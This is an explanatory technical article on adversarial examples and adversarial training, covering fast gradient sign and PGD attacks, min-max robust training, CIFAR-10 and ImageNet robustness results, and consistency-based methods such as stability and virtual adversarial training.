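# Adversarial training for stable predictions, from image classifiers to language models

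## How small input changes alter a prediction

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model's predictions stable. For each training input, an algorithm looks for the small change that most worsens the current model's prediction. The training step then updates the model to predict well on the changed input. Researchers first developed the method in 2013 and 2014 for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and later adapted it to text classifiers and to language models that generate text. A perturbation is a change to the input that should not change the right answer. An adversarial example is an input deliberately perturbed to make the model err.

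Adversarial examples got their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label. For photographs, the change was too small to see, and the network labeled every altered image in one set "ostrich". Random noise caused far fewer errors. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data.

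### Scores, losses and gradients

A classifier receives its input as a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). For an image these are the brightness values of the pixels. From them the model calculates a score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With only two classes a single score z is enough, and the probability of the first class is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

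The simplest classifiers are linear. They multiply each feature (each number in the input) by a weight and add up the results to get a score, z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where b is a constant. The logistic function converts the score to a probability, so a score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 0.5 gives 0.62, and a score of −0.5 gives 0.38. A neural network computes its scores through many layers of such weighted sums, with simple nonlinear functions in between.

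Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which for classifiers is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right class. If that probability is 0.62, the loss is 0.48, and if it is 0.38, the loss is 0.97. The gradient of the loss lists, for each number that could change, the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. Ordinary training holds the data fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attack changes the input instead, keeping the weights fixed and using the gradient with respect to the input to make the loss rise. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so the attack takes little more computation than a training step.

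### How far the input may move

The perturbation set contains all the changes to an input that the model should withstand. Without this limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. For images, the set usually contains every change δ whose size, measured by a norm, is at most a budget ε. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a max-norm budget lets every pixel change by up to ε at the same time. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so all the pixels share the budget, and a larger change to one leaves less for the others.

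The same ε allows changes of very different sizes under the max norm and the Euclidean norm. If 1,000 features each move by 0.01, the change has a max norm of 0.01 and a Euclidean norm of about 0.32. Zhao (2026) therefore treats the norm and the radius ε as part of the specification of robustness in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a physical reason for the max norm. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, and a classifier should not react to differences that small. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found this reasonable but arbitrary. Changing one corner pixel by ε has the same max norm as changing every pixel by ε, though the two changes do not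 look equally large to a person.

### Many small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets of the input space that are rarely found by chance but lie close to every ordinary image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. Goodfellow and colleagues later proposed a simpler explanation, that models behave too much like linear ones.

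Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.01 (a max-norm budget of ε = 0.01). An input has a score of 0.5, so the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.62. An attacker who knows the weights lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every feature with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0, to −0.5. The probability of the correct class drops to 0.38, and the predicted class flips.

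If a coin toss decides the direction of each move, the contributions are still ±0.001 each, but most of them cancel. The total is typically about 0.001 × √1000 ≈ 0.03, so the probability barely moves from 0.62. In general, with n features and weights of size m, the worst perturbation shifts the score by εmn and a random one by about εm√n, so the worst is √n times stronger. That factor is about 32 here and would be close to 390 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has some 150,000 numbers. This is why a model can tolerate visible noise and still fail on an invisible change, and why training on randomly noised inputs is a poor substitute for training on the worst ones.

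The example also contains a recipe for attack. When the right class is the one with the positive weights' support, the slope of the loss along feature i is −(1 − p)wᵢ, here −0.38wᵢ. Its sign is the opposite of the weight's sign, which is exactly the direction in which the attacker moved that feature. So the attacker can ignore the weights and read the directions off the gradient:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

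where L is the loss, y the right label and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method.

Over a short enough distance, a deep network's loss is roughly linear in its input, even though the network has no single weight per pixel: L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, where the g's are the slopes. The max norm limits each pixel's change separately to ε, so the sum is largest when every pixel changes by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This step depends only on the sign of each slope. The Euclidean norm limits the combined size of the changes, so pixels with steeper slopes should change more, and the best step is ε · g/‖g‖₂, the gradient rescaled to length ε. Both steps are still standard tools. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses both, and after each step it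 clamps pixel values to the valid brightness range.

The sign step is exactly the worst perturbation for a linear two-class model, but only an approximation for a deep network, because the gradient can change along the way. Stronger attacks therefore take several small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

Even so, the single step raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% when Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST, a standard set of digit images. They used ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which visibly changes the digits but leaves them readable to people. With the same ε, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. On photographs, they changed the output of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, with an ε of only 0.007.

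The linear account may also explain why the same altered image fools several models. Models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change to the input that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in the others. When a neural network and a plain linear classifier both misclassified images altered to fool the network, they picked the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

### Is linearity really the cause?

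Tanay and Griffin found the argument unconvincing. They pointed out that the shift and the clean score both grow with the number of features, so the ratio between them stays the same. To test this, they enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of features by more than 50. Making a linear classifier fail on 99% of the digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel at either size, whereas a far smaller change should have been enough at the larger size if dimension alone were to blame. They also built a toy problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image had noise on the left half and a right half that was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to use only the right half, so any perturbation that flipped its answer had to visibly change the right half from one shade towards the other.

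Many dimensions may not be sufficient for a small input change to alter a prediction, because the outcome also depends on how the clean score grows as features are added. The worked example above assumed a clean score of 0.5. With a score of 5, the same attack would have left the probability at 0.98. Enlarging an image mostly repeats existing evidence, so the score and the shift grow together. Where the evidence from different features partly cancels, the clean score grows more slowly than the shift, and the attack becomes more effective. None of this affects the comparison with random noise or the fast gradient sign method, which needs the loss to be roughly linear only over the distance ε.

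In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) later attributed models' sensitivity to small input changes to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. On this view, the model has learned something true about the data that people cannot see.

Another line of work starts from superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe an attack that slightly activates many overlapping concepts, so that their negligible effects on one target add up. The linear argument adds small effects in the same way, but across inputs rather than concepts inside the model. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability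 from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, could calculate the best attack on small artificial networks from the overlaps alone. Attacks found by gradient search pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions). They call superposition a sufficient but not necessary cause. Superposition may also fit with the explanation based on non-robust features, since *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes a model drop these features, leaving it fewer concepts to store. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

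### Why a pixel can move slightly and a word cannot

All of this assumes that the input can change by a small amount. A pixel's brightness can go from 0.50 to 0.51, and the result is still an image. Text can't change this gradually, because a language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. The simplest way to represent a token as numbers is a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Changing the 1 to 0.99 and one of the 0s to 0.01 gives a list that doesn't represent any token.

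One-hot vectors also fail to show which words are close in meaning. Any two differ in exactly two places, by 1 in each, so "film" is as far from "movie" as it is from "Tuesday". A budget ε would therefore permit either every swap at a given position or none. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) lists these as the two obstacles for text: there is no clear way to measure how far apart two sentences are, and no direct way to follow a gradient from one to the other.

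Small edits to text can also change a model's prediction. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) represented a character swap as a vector with −1 at the old character's position and +1 at the new one's, and used the gradient to estimate which swap would raise the loss most. In one news item, they changed a single letter, turning "mood" into "mooP", and a classifier that had labeled the story world news with 57% confidence labeled it science and technology with 95% confidence. Whole words are harder to swap without changing the correct label. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" should change the prediction, so that swap does not belong in the perturbation set.

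Small changes can instead be made to a token's embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers that the model learns during training and uses in place of the one-hot vector. Those numbers can change by 0.01, so the fast gradient sign method or its Euclidean version works on them. However, the shifted embedding generally matches no token, so nobody could type an input that produces it.

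### What training can demand, and why

Once the search has found a harmful perturbation δ, training can teach the model to predict the correct label on the perturbed input by adding the ordinary loss on that input, −log p(y | x + δ), to the loss on the clean input. Alternatively, it can teach the model to keep its clean-input prediction, right or wrong, by adding a consistency loss that penalizes the difference between the model's clean and perturbed probabilities. This difference is often measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal.

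The two demands have different effects when the model is already wrong on the clean input. Suppose it gives the right class a probability of 0.38 on both the clean and the perturbed input. The consistency loss is zero because the prediction hasn't changed, while the label loss is 0.97, and reducing it raises the probability of the right class. The consistency loss needs no label, however, so training can also apply it to unlabeled data, as Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) did in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. Both demands assume that the perturbation doesn't change the right answer. If the set of allowed perturbations includes a swap like "good" for "bad", either demand trains the model to make a mistake.

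People have wanted adversarial training both to defend against attackers who choose the inputs and to act as regularisation, meaning to improve performance on new data that no one has tampered with. Goodfellow and colleagues reported some improvement in both on MNIST. Adversarial training cut a network's error rate on fast-gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. On clean digits, it cut a large network's error rate from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%, or about 36 fewer mistakes in 10,000 test images.

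A method can work as a regulariser without working as a defence. A regulariser only has to raise accuracy on ordinary test data, even if no real input could contain the perturbations used in training, whereas a defence has to hold against whatever an attacker can actually send. Miyato and colleagues proposed their training only as a regulariser because it perturbs embeddings, which an outsider presumably cannot reach.

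## Training on the most damaging perturbation in image classification

An attacker can change the pixels of an image, so for image classifiers adversarial training can work as a defence as well as a regulariser. The main approach is to specify which perturbations the model must withstand, then train it to have a low loss on the most damaging of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on the MNIST digits in 2014. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) then gave the approach the mathematical form that researchers still use.

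### Half clean, half perturbed

For each training image, Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on the clean image and the loss on its fast-gradient-sign version:

½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), y).

The perturbations were recomputed throughout training so that they always targeted the network's current weights. The network already used dropout, a regulariser that randomly switches off units during training. Adding the perturbed digits to the training data cut its error rate on clean test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

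The researchers made two further changes to reach the 0.78% error mentioned earlier. They widened each layer from 240 units to 1,600, and they used the error on perturbed validation digits to decide when to stop training, because the error on clean ones had leveled off while the perturbed error had not. Four of five runs ended at 0.77% and one at 0.83%. Their average is statistically no better than the 0.79% of the best competing method.

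The adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of the fast-gradient-sign digits, and it was still very confident in those mistakes (81.4% on average). Perturbations computed against an ordinary network fooled it slightly more often (19.6%) than perturbations computed against the adversarially trained network itself. An attack normally works best on the network it was computed for, so the adversarially trained network's own gradient may have become a poor guide to its worst perturbation.

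Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on random noise as a control. A network trained with noise that moved every pixel up or down by ε at random misclassified 86.2% of digits perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, and one trained with noise that moved each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4%. A network with no protective training misclassifies 89.4%, so the noise gave almost no protection. Random changes mostly cancel out, as the √n calculation above showed, and many of them lower the loss.

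### The linear case has an exact answer

For a linear classifier with two classes, a short calculation gives the worst-case loss without any search. Write the label y as 1 or −1, and the score as w·x + b. The loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is the softplus function. A perturbation δ adds −y(w·δ) to the expression inside ζ. The worst one is the sign step described earlier, δᵢ = −yε · sign(wᵢ), which adds ε|wᵢ| for each pixel and ε‖w‖₁ in total, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

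ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

(Goodfellow and colleagues print y in front of the whole bracket. That agrees with this formula for y = 1, but gives the penalty the wrong sign for y = −1.)

This looks like L1 weight decay, a regulariser that adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep the weights small, but adversarial training puts the penalty inside ζ. The earlier classifier has 1,000 weights of size 0.1, so with ε = 0.01, ε‖w‖₁ = 1. If the clean score is 0.5 in favour of the right class, the worst perturbation raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.97. If it is 5 in favour of the right class, the loss rises only from 0.007 to 0.018. Weight decay with λ = 0.01 would add 1 to the loss in both cases.

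Unlike weight decay, adversarial training largely stops penalizing large weights once the classifier separates the classes by a wide margin. If the model is too weak to reach such margins, the penalty persists and makes a poor fit worse.

Weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do, and the overestimate is even larger in a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on MNIST from adversarial training with ε = 0.25. A weight-decay coefficient one hundredth as large, applied only to the first layer, left the network stuck at over 5% error on the training data. Smaller coefficients allowed it to learn but didn't improve its test error.

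### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues started from the guarantee they wanted. They first fixed a perturbation set S, then looked for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is training. There is no separate term for the clean image. Leaving the image unchanged is one of the options in S, so the clean loss can never exceed the maximum. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied them from 1939 on.

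This approach is attractive because the resulting robustness wouldn't depend on any particular attack. If the worst loss in S is close to zero for an image, no perturbation in S can make the network misclassify it, including perturbations from attacks not yet invented.

They used max-norm budgets of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, and 8 brightness levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck.

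A deep network has no formula for the inner maximum, so they searched for it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts at a random point within the budget and repeats the step

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves the result back to the nearest allowed image. For the max norm this just means clipping. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 and may change by 8, and the random start puts it at 105. Two upward steps of size 2 would take it to 109, and the projection cuts that back to 108. On CIFAR-10 they took 7 steps of size 2, and on MNIST 40 steps of size 0.01. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed image.

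The repeated steps were essential. Mądry and colleagues also trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on fast-gradient-sign examples, which take far less computation to produce. It classified 95.1% of such examples correctly, but 0.0% of the examples that PGD produced under the same limit on perturbation size. It also did better on the single-step examples than on clean photographs (90.3%). They attributed this to "label leaking", in which the single-step attack makes such a narrow range of changes that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The same architecture trained with PGD scored 56.1% on single-step examples, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20.

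### Does the search find the worst perturbation?

PGD can get stuck at a local maximum, a perturbation whose loss no small change can increase, even if another perturbation in the set has a much higher loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues picked a few test images and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different perturbations, about as far apart as random points in the set, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. This was true of ordinary networks and of adversarially trained ones, whose losses were much lower.

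They concluded that PGD is probably about as good as any attack that relies on gradients, and that a network trained against it should resist the others too. This is a conjecture. Gradient searches from random starts didn't find a perturbation with a far higher loss, but a rare one could still exist.

### From the worst perturbation to a training step

Once PGD has found a perturbation, the training step holds it fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. It isn't obvious that this is right, because the worst perturbation changes when the weights do. Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed this problem with their own method, which used the sign function. That function is flat almost everywhere, so their gradient contained no information about how the perturbation would change with the weights. They tried smoother perturbations that provided this information, but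 the regularising effect was weaker.

Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, applies if the loss is smooth in the weights and the search for the worst perturbation has found the exact and only maximum. The gradient of the worst-case loss then equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that perturbation, with the perturbation held fixed, so the calculation can ignore how the worst perturbation changes with the weights.

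This is easy to check for the linear classifier. With δ held fixed at −yε · sign(w), the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to w is q · (ε · sign(w) − yx), where q is the probability that the model gives the wrong class on the perturbed input. The exact worst-case loss, ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)), has the same gradient.

Training deep networks doesn't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, because the loss has kinks and PGD finds local maxima, not necessarily the global maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands on a kink, and that a local maximum is still the worst point in some smaller region of S, so the training step reduces the worst-case loss in that region.

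Their argument has another gap, because they apply the theorem to any maximum, including tied ones. Suppose the model has a single weight θ, currently 0, and two perturbations have losses 1 + θ and 1 − θ, so they are tied. Training on the first lowers θ, which raises the loss on the second, so the worst-case loss goes up. Near-ties may well be common, since the restart experiment found many distinct perturbations with almost equal losses. Most of the support for the method comes from experiments, in which the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

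### Larger networks, and the 2017 results

Robust classification also takes a larger network. A straight line may separate two groups of points but still cut through the small boxes of allowed perturbations around them. A boundary that avoids all the boxes has to bend more. Mądry and colleagues found that small MNIST networks classified digits accurately after ordinary training, but predicted the same digit for every image when trained against PGD. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% on clean photographs and from 43.7% to 45.8% against 20-step PGD.

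Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model classifies correctly under a stated attack. The best MNIST network had a robust accuracy of 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, and an accuracy of 98.8% on clean digits. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.8%, which the paper called "still far from satisfactory". But it was only 3.5% for an ordinarily trained network of the same design, which classified 95.2% of clean photographs correctly.

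The gap between the two datasets may come partly from how easy MNIST is to protect. Mądry and colleagues found that the robust network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Together with the function that follows, such a filter acts as a threshold, outputting zero for every pixel below a certain brightness. MNIST pixels are almost all close to black or white, so a threshold can remove a change of 0.3 without losing the digit. Photographs contain many intermediate shades, which a threshold would destroy. Thresholding isn't enough on its own, however. When Mądry and colleagues built it and other features of the robust network into new networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

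### The limits of the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the inner search finds the worst perturbation. A successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable on a given image, but a failed attack may have missed a perturbation that works. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) therefore describes measured robust accuracy as an upper bound on the true figure. For example, the MNIST network scored 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps and one starting point, but 89.3% with 100 steps, 20 starting points and the same perturbation budget.

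To make results comparable, most image researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, not all of which need gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, though a stronger attack might still lower that accuracy. Certified robustness would rule this out, because it is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction on a given image. But Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that certified defences are often slow to run or score lower under attack than adversarially trained models.

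The guarantee also covers only perturbations within the chosen set. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply once the perturbation budget slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training. No classifier could stay accurate as the budget kept growing, since changing each pixel by slightly more than 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniform grey square.

The min-max problem averages over all images the model could be given, but training uses only a limited sample of them. This leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images gets worse as training continues, even though the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy holds steady. Huang and colleagues describe this effect, crediting Rice and colleagues (2020). Clean accuracy alone doesn't reveal the problem, but one way to catch it is to use the error on perturbed validation images to decide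 when to stop training, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014.

### What has raised robust accuracy since 2017

According to Huang and colleagues, the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far is to train on large numbers of synthetic images. A diffusion model generates these images by turning random noise into a picture step by step. In the CIFAR-10 work, the diffusion model is trained only on CIFAR-10, so no new photographs are used.

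Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out how large the network and the synthetic dataset should be. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the formula

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images, and A, B, E, α and β are constants. B and E depend on the quality of the images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The fit suggested that the previous record holder was too large and had seen too few images. A network with 79 million parameters then beat that model, which had 267 million, by about one point with the same amount of training computation. Their largest network reached 73.71%.

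*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised that to 75.28% without further training. It adds an operator to the trained network before each activation function, the simple nonlinear function between layers. Whenever an internal value is close to its average over the training set, the operator replaces it with that average. The idea is that small deviations from the average carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them.

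| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | Mądry and colleagues |
| Later recipe, no synthetic images | 84.6% | 55.3% | Huang and colleagues |
| 1 million synthetic images | 91.1% | 63.4% | Huang and colleagues |
| 20 million synthetic images, longer training | 92.4% | 67.3% | Huang and colleagues |
| 50 million synthetic images, larger network | 93.3% | 70.7% | Huang and colleagues |
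| Network and dataset size chosen by formula | 93.7% | 73.7% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| The same network with averaging operator | 93.6% | 75.3% | Amini and colleagues |

All rows use a max-norm budget of 8/255. The first row gives accuracy against 20-step PGD and the others against AutoAttack, which is usually harder, so the table if anything understates the progress since 2017. Most of the later recipes also use the TRADES loss, which rewards agreement between clean and perturbed predictions. The rows differ in more than one way, so they don't isolate the effect of the synthetic images. Still, accuracy was eight points higher with the first million synthetic images, even though the network was slightly smaller than the one trained without them.

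The last gain in the table deserves more caution than the others. Near the average, the new operator's output is constant, so no gradient passes through it. This can produce gradient masking, in which a model seems robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to damaging perturbations that still exist. AutoAttack's gradient-free part offers some protection. A stronger check is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Here, it could ignore the operator when computing gradients. This concern doesn't apply to the 73.71% result, which comes from training alone.

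On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is 4/255. Amini and colleagues' operator raised the leaderboard record for accuracy under attack from 59.56% to 62.12%, with 78.8% accuracy on clean photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench and found none more recent than 2024, so these were still the records in mid-2026.

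Huang and colleagues' own 2026 method doesn't beat them, reaching 72.03% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on ImageNet, but it makes more use of the same diffusion models. It trains on the generated images and adds a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal representation of a perturbed image towards the diffusion model's representation of the original. On ImageNet, one network's robust accuracy rose from 49.4% to 54.3% with synthetic images, and to 56.4% with the extra term as well. Its clean accuracy rose from 71.9% to 76.3% over the two steps. The extra term seems to help because the diffusion model has learned to generate images. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network trained to classify noisy images, CIFAR-10 robust accuracy fell from 64.1% to 62.6%, lower than without the extra term.

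### How far is there to go?

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations, so these estimates extrapolate far beyond the data.

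To find out why accuracy should have a ceiling, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images (out of 10,000) on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. They judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed what their labels said. Some were just unclear. In others the attack had produced a recognisable animal of the wrong kind, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling.

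If this is right, the standard perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 is too large. It allows changes that alter the correct label, so training a network to withstand them teaches it wrong labels. However, the sample is small, and the researchers judged the images themselves. The invalid images also explain only part of the network's shortfall, since it scores 79.5% without them, while people would score about 96%.

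Salvatore and colleagues see a much larger gap between image classifiers and human vision. Starting from random noise, they searched for images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence, and estimated how many independent directions these images vary in. The estimate for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, compared with around 20 or fewer for real photographs of one class. They argue that nearly any image is therefore close to one the network would confidently label "cat", which is why a tiny perturbation can change its label. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower estimates, but even the most robust had estimates far above those for real photographs.

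## Training clean and perturbed predictions to agree

Mądry and colleagues train a network to give the right label on the worst perturbed image. Another approach penalizes the network for changing its prediction, whatever the right label is. The usual penalty is the KL divergence between the clean prediction p and the perturbed prediction q,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ),

where k runs over the classes.

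Suppose the first of two classes is correct, and a classifier gives them probabilities (0.9, 0.1) on a clean image and (0.6, 0.4) on a perturbed copy. The label loss on the copy is −log 0.6 = 0.51. The KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.23.

This penalty needs no label, but it ignores wrong predictions that stay the same under perturbation. A network that made the same prediction for every image would have a perfect consistency loss. The methods below therefore all add the consistency loss to an ordinary label loss. They differ mainly in how they choose the perturbation and measure disagreement.

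### Stability training: random noise

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, were concerned with accidental changes, not attacks. Their classifier gave "fox" a score of 27% on one video frame and 63% on the next, although the two frames looked identical. Compressing, resizing or cropping a picture could have similar effects. Their training loss is

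L₀(x, y) + α · D(f(x), f(x′)),

where L₀ is the loss for the original task, f(x) is the network's output, D measures the distance between two outputs and α sets the weight of the penalty. The copy x′ is the image x with independent Gaussian noise added to each pixel.

The noisy copy appears only in D. Data augmentation, the more common technique, applies the task loss to noisy copies as well. Zheng and colleagues tried that on a ranking task, where a network judges which of two images looks more like a third. The score is the number of correct judgments minus wrong ones, counting only cases near the top of the search results. Trained without noise, the network scored 7,312 on the original images. Data augmentation cut this to 6,300 at a noise level of 0.1 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) and to 5,065 at 0.2, while stability training raised it to 7,368. On compressed images, stability training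 raised the score from 7,286 to 7,360.

On ImageNet, stability training left accuracy on the original photographs almost unchanged (77.9% against 77.8%) and raised it from 61.1% to 67.9% on heavily compressed ones. It also took little compute, since only the last layers needed the extra training.

For classification, the paper calls the distance D the KL divergence, but its formula, −Σ pₖ log qₖ, is the cross-entropy. The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. In the example above, the KL divergence is 0.23, the entropy is 0.33 and the cross-entropy is 0.55, each rounded separately. Two identical predictions still have a positive cross-entropy unless they are completely certain, so minimizing it can encourage confidence as well as agreement.

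In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) repeated the comparison between stability training and data augmentation on 200 ImageNet classes. Augmentation with noise on every image did better than stability training at one realistic noise level but worse at most others, and badly chosen settings greatly reduced the network's accuracy on clean images. Stability training was much less sensitive to its settings. It processes twice as many images per pass through the data, but doubling the training time for augmentation barely improved the best augmented network.

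Laermann and colleagues also changed the penalty for perturbations such as rotation, where neither picture is obviously the original. Because KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, they averaged the two directions. In the example, the divergence is 0.23 from clean to perturbed and 0.31 from perturbed to clean, so the average is 0.27.

Stability training is useful against compression and noise, but it doesn't defend against an attacker, because random noise is a poor guide to the worst perturbation. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The network classified 94.64% of the clean photographs correctly, but only 0.15% after 20 steps of PGD.

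### Virtual adversarial training: the direction of greatest change

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, replaced the random noise with the perturbation that changes the prediction most:

r* = the r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε that maximises KL(p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x + r)).

The method is called "virtual" because it uses the network's current prediction in place of the label. The full loss is the label loss on the labeled images plus α times the average KL divergence over all images, labeled or not. The main experiments kept α at 1 and tuned only ε.

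A single gradient step from the clean image can't find r*. At r = 0 the two predictions are identical, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero too. What matters close to the image is the curvature:

KL ≈ ½ rᵀHr,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to r. The worst r of length ε points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which the divergence curves upward most steeply.

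For a CIFAR-10 photograph, H has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or more than 9 million. Power iteration finds the steepest direction without computing them all. It starts with a random vector d of length 1, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each multiplication stretches d most along the steepest direction. Miyato and colleagues compute Hd with a single backpropagation. They move a tiny distance ξ along d, compute the gradient of the KL divergence there, and divide by ξ.

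Suppose the curvature is 10 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the random start is d = (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying by H gives (6, 0.8), and rescaling to unit length gives (0.99, 0.13). For the same perturbation size, this change of direction raises the KL divergence from 42% of its maximum to 98%.

One iteration was enough in practice. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues infer that the largest eigenvalue of H is far larger than the next. The small number of classes also helps, because ten probabilities that add up to one have only nine degrees of freedom. H therefore has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, and multiplying d by H once removes its components in all other directions.

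The unlabeled images help by showing where the data lie. In a toy problem with 8 labeled and 1,000 unlabeled points, the network's decision boundary at first cut through clusters. The KL penalty was highest for points next to the boundary, because a small perturbation could change their predictions. Training therefore pushed the boundary into the gaps between clusters, and the network gave all the points in each cluster the same label as its few labeled points.

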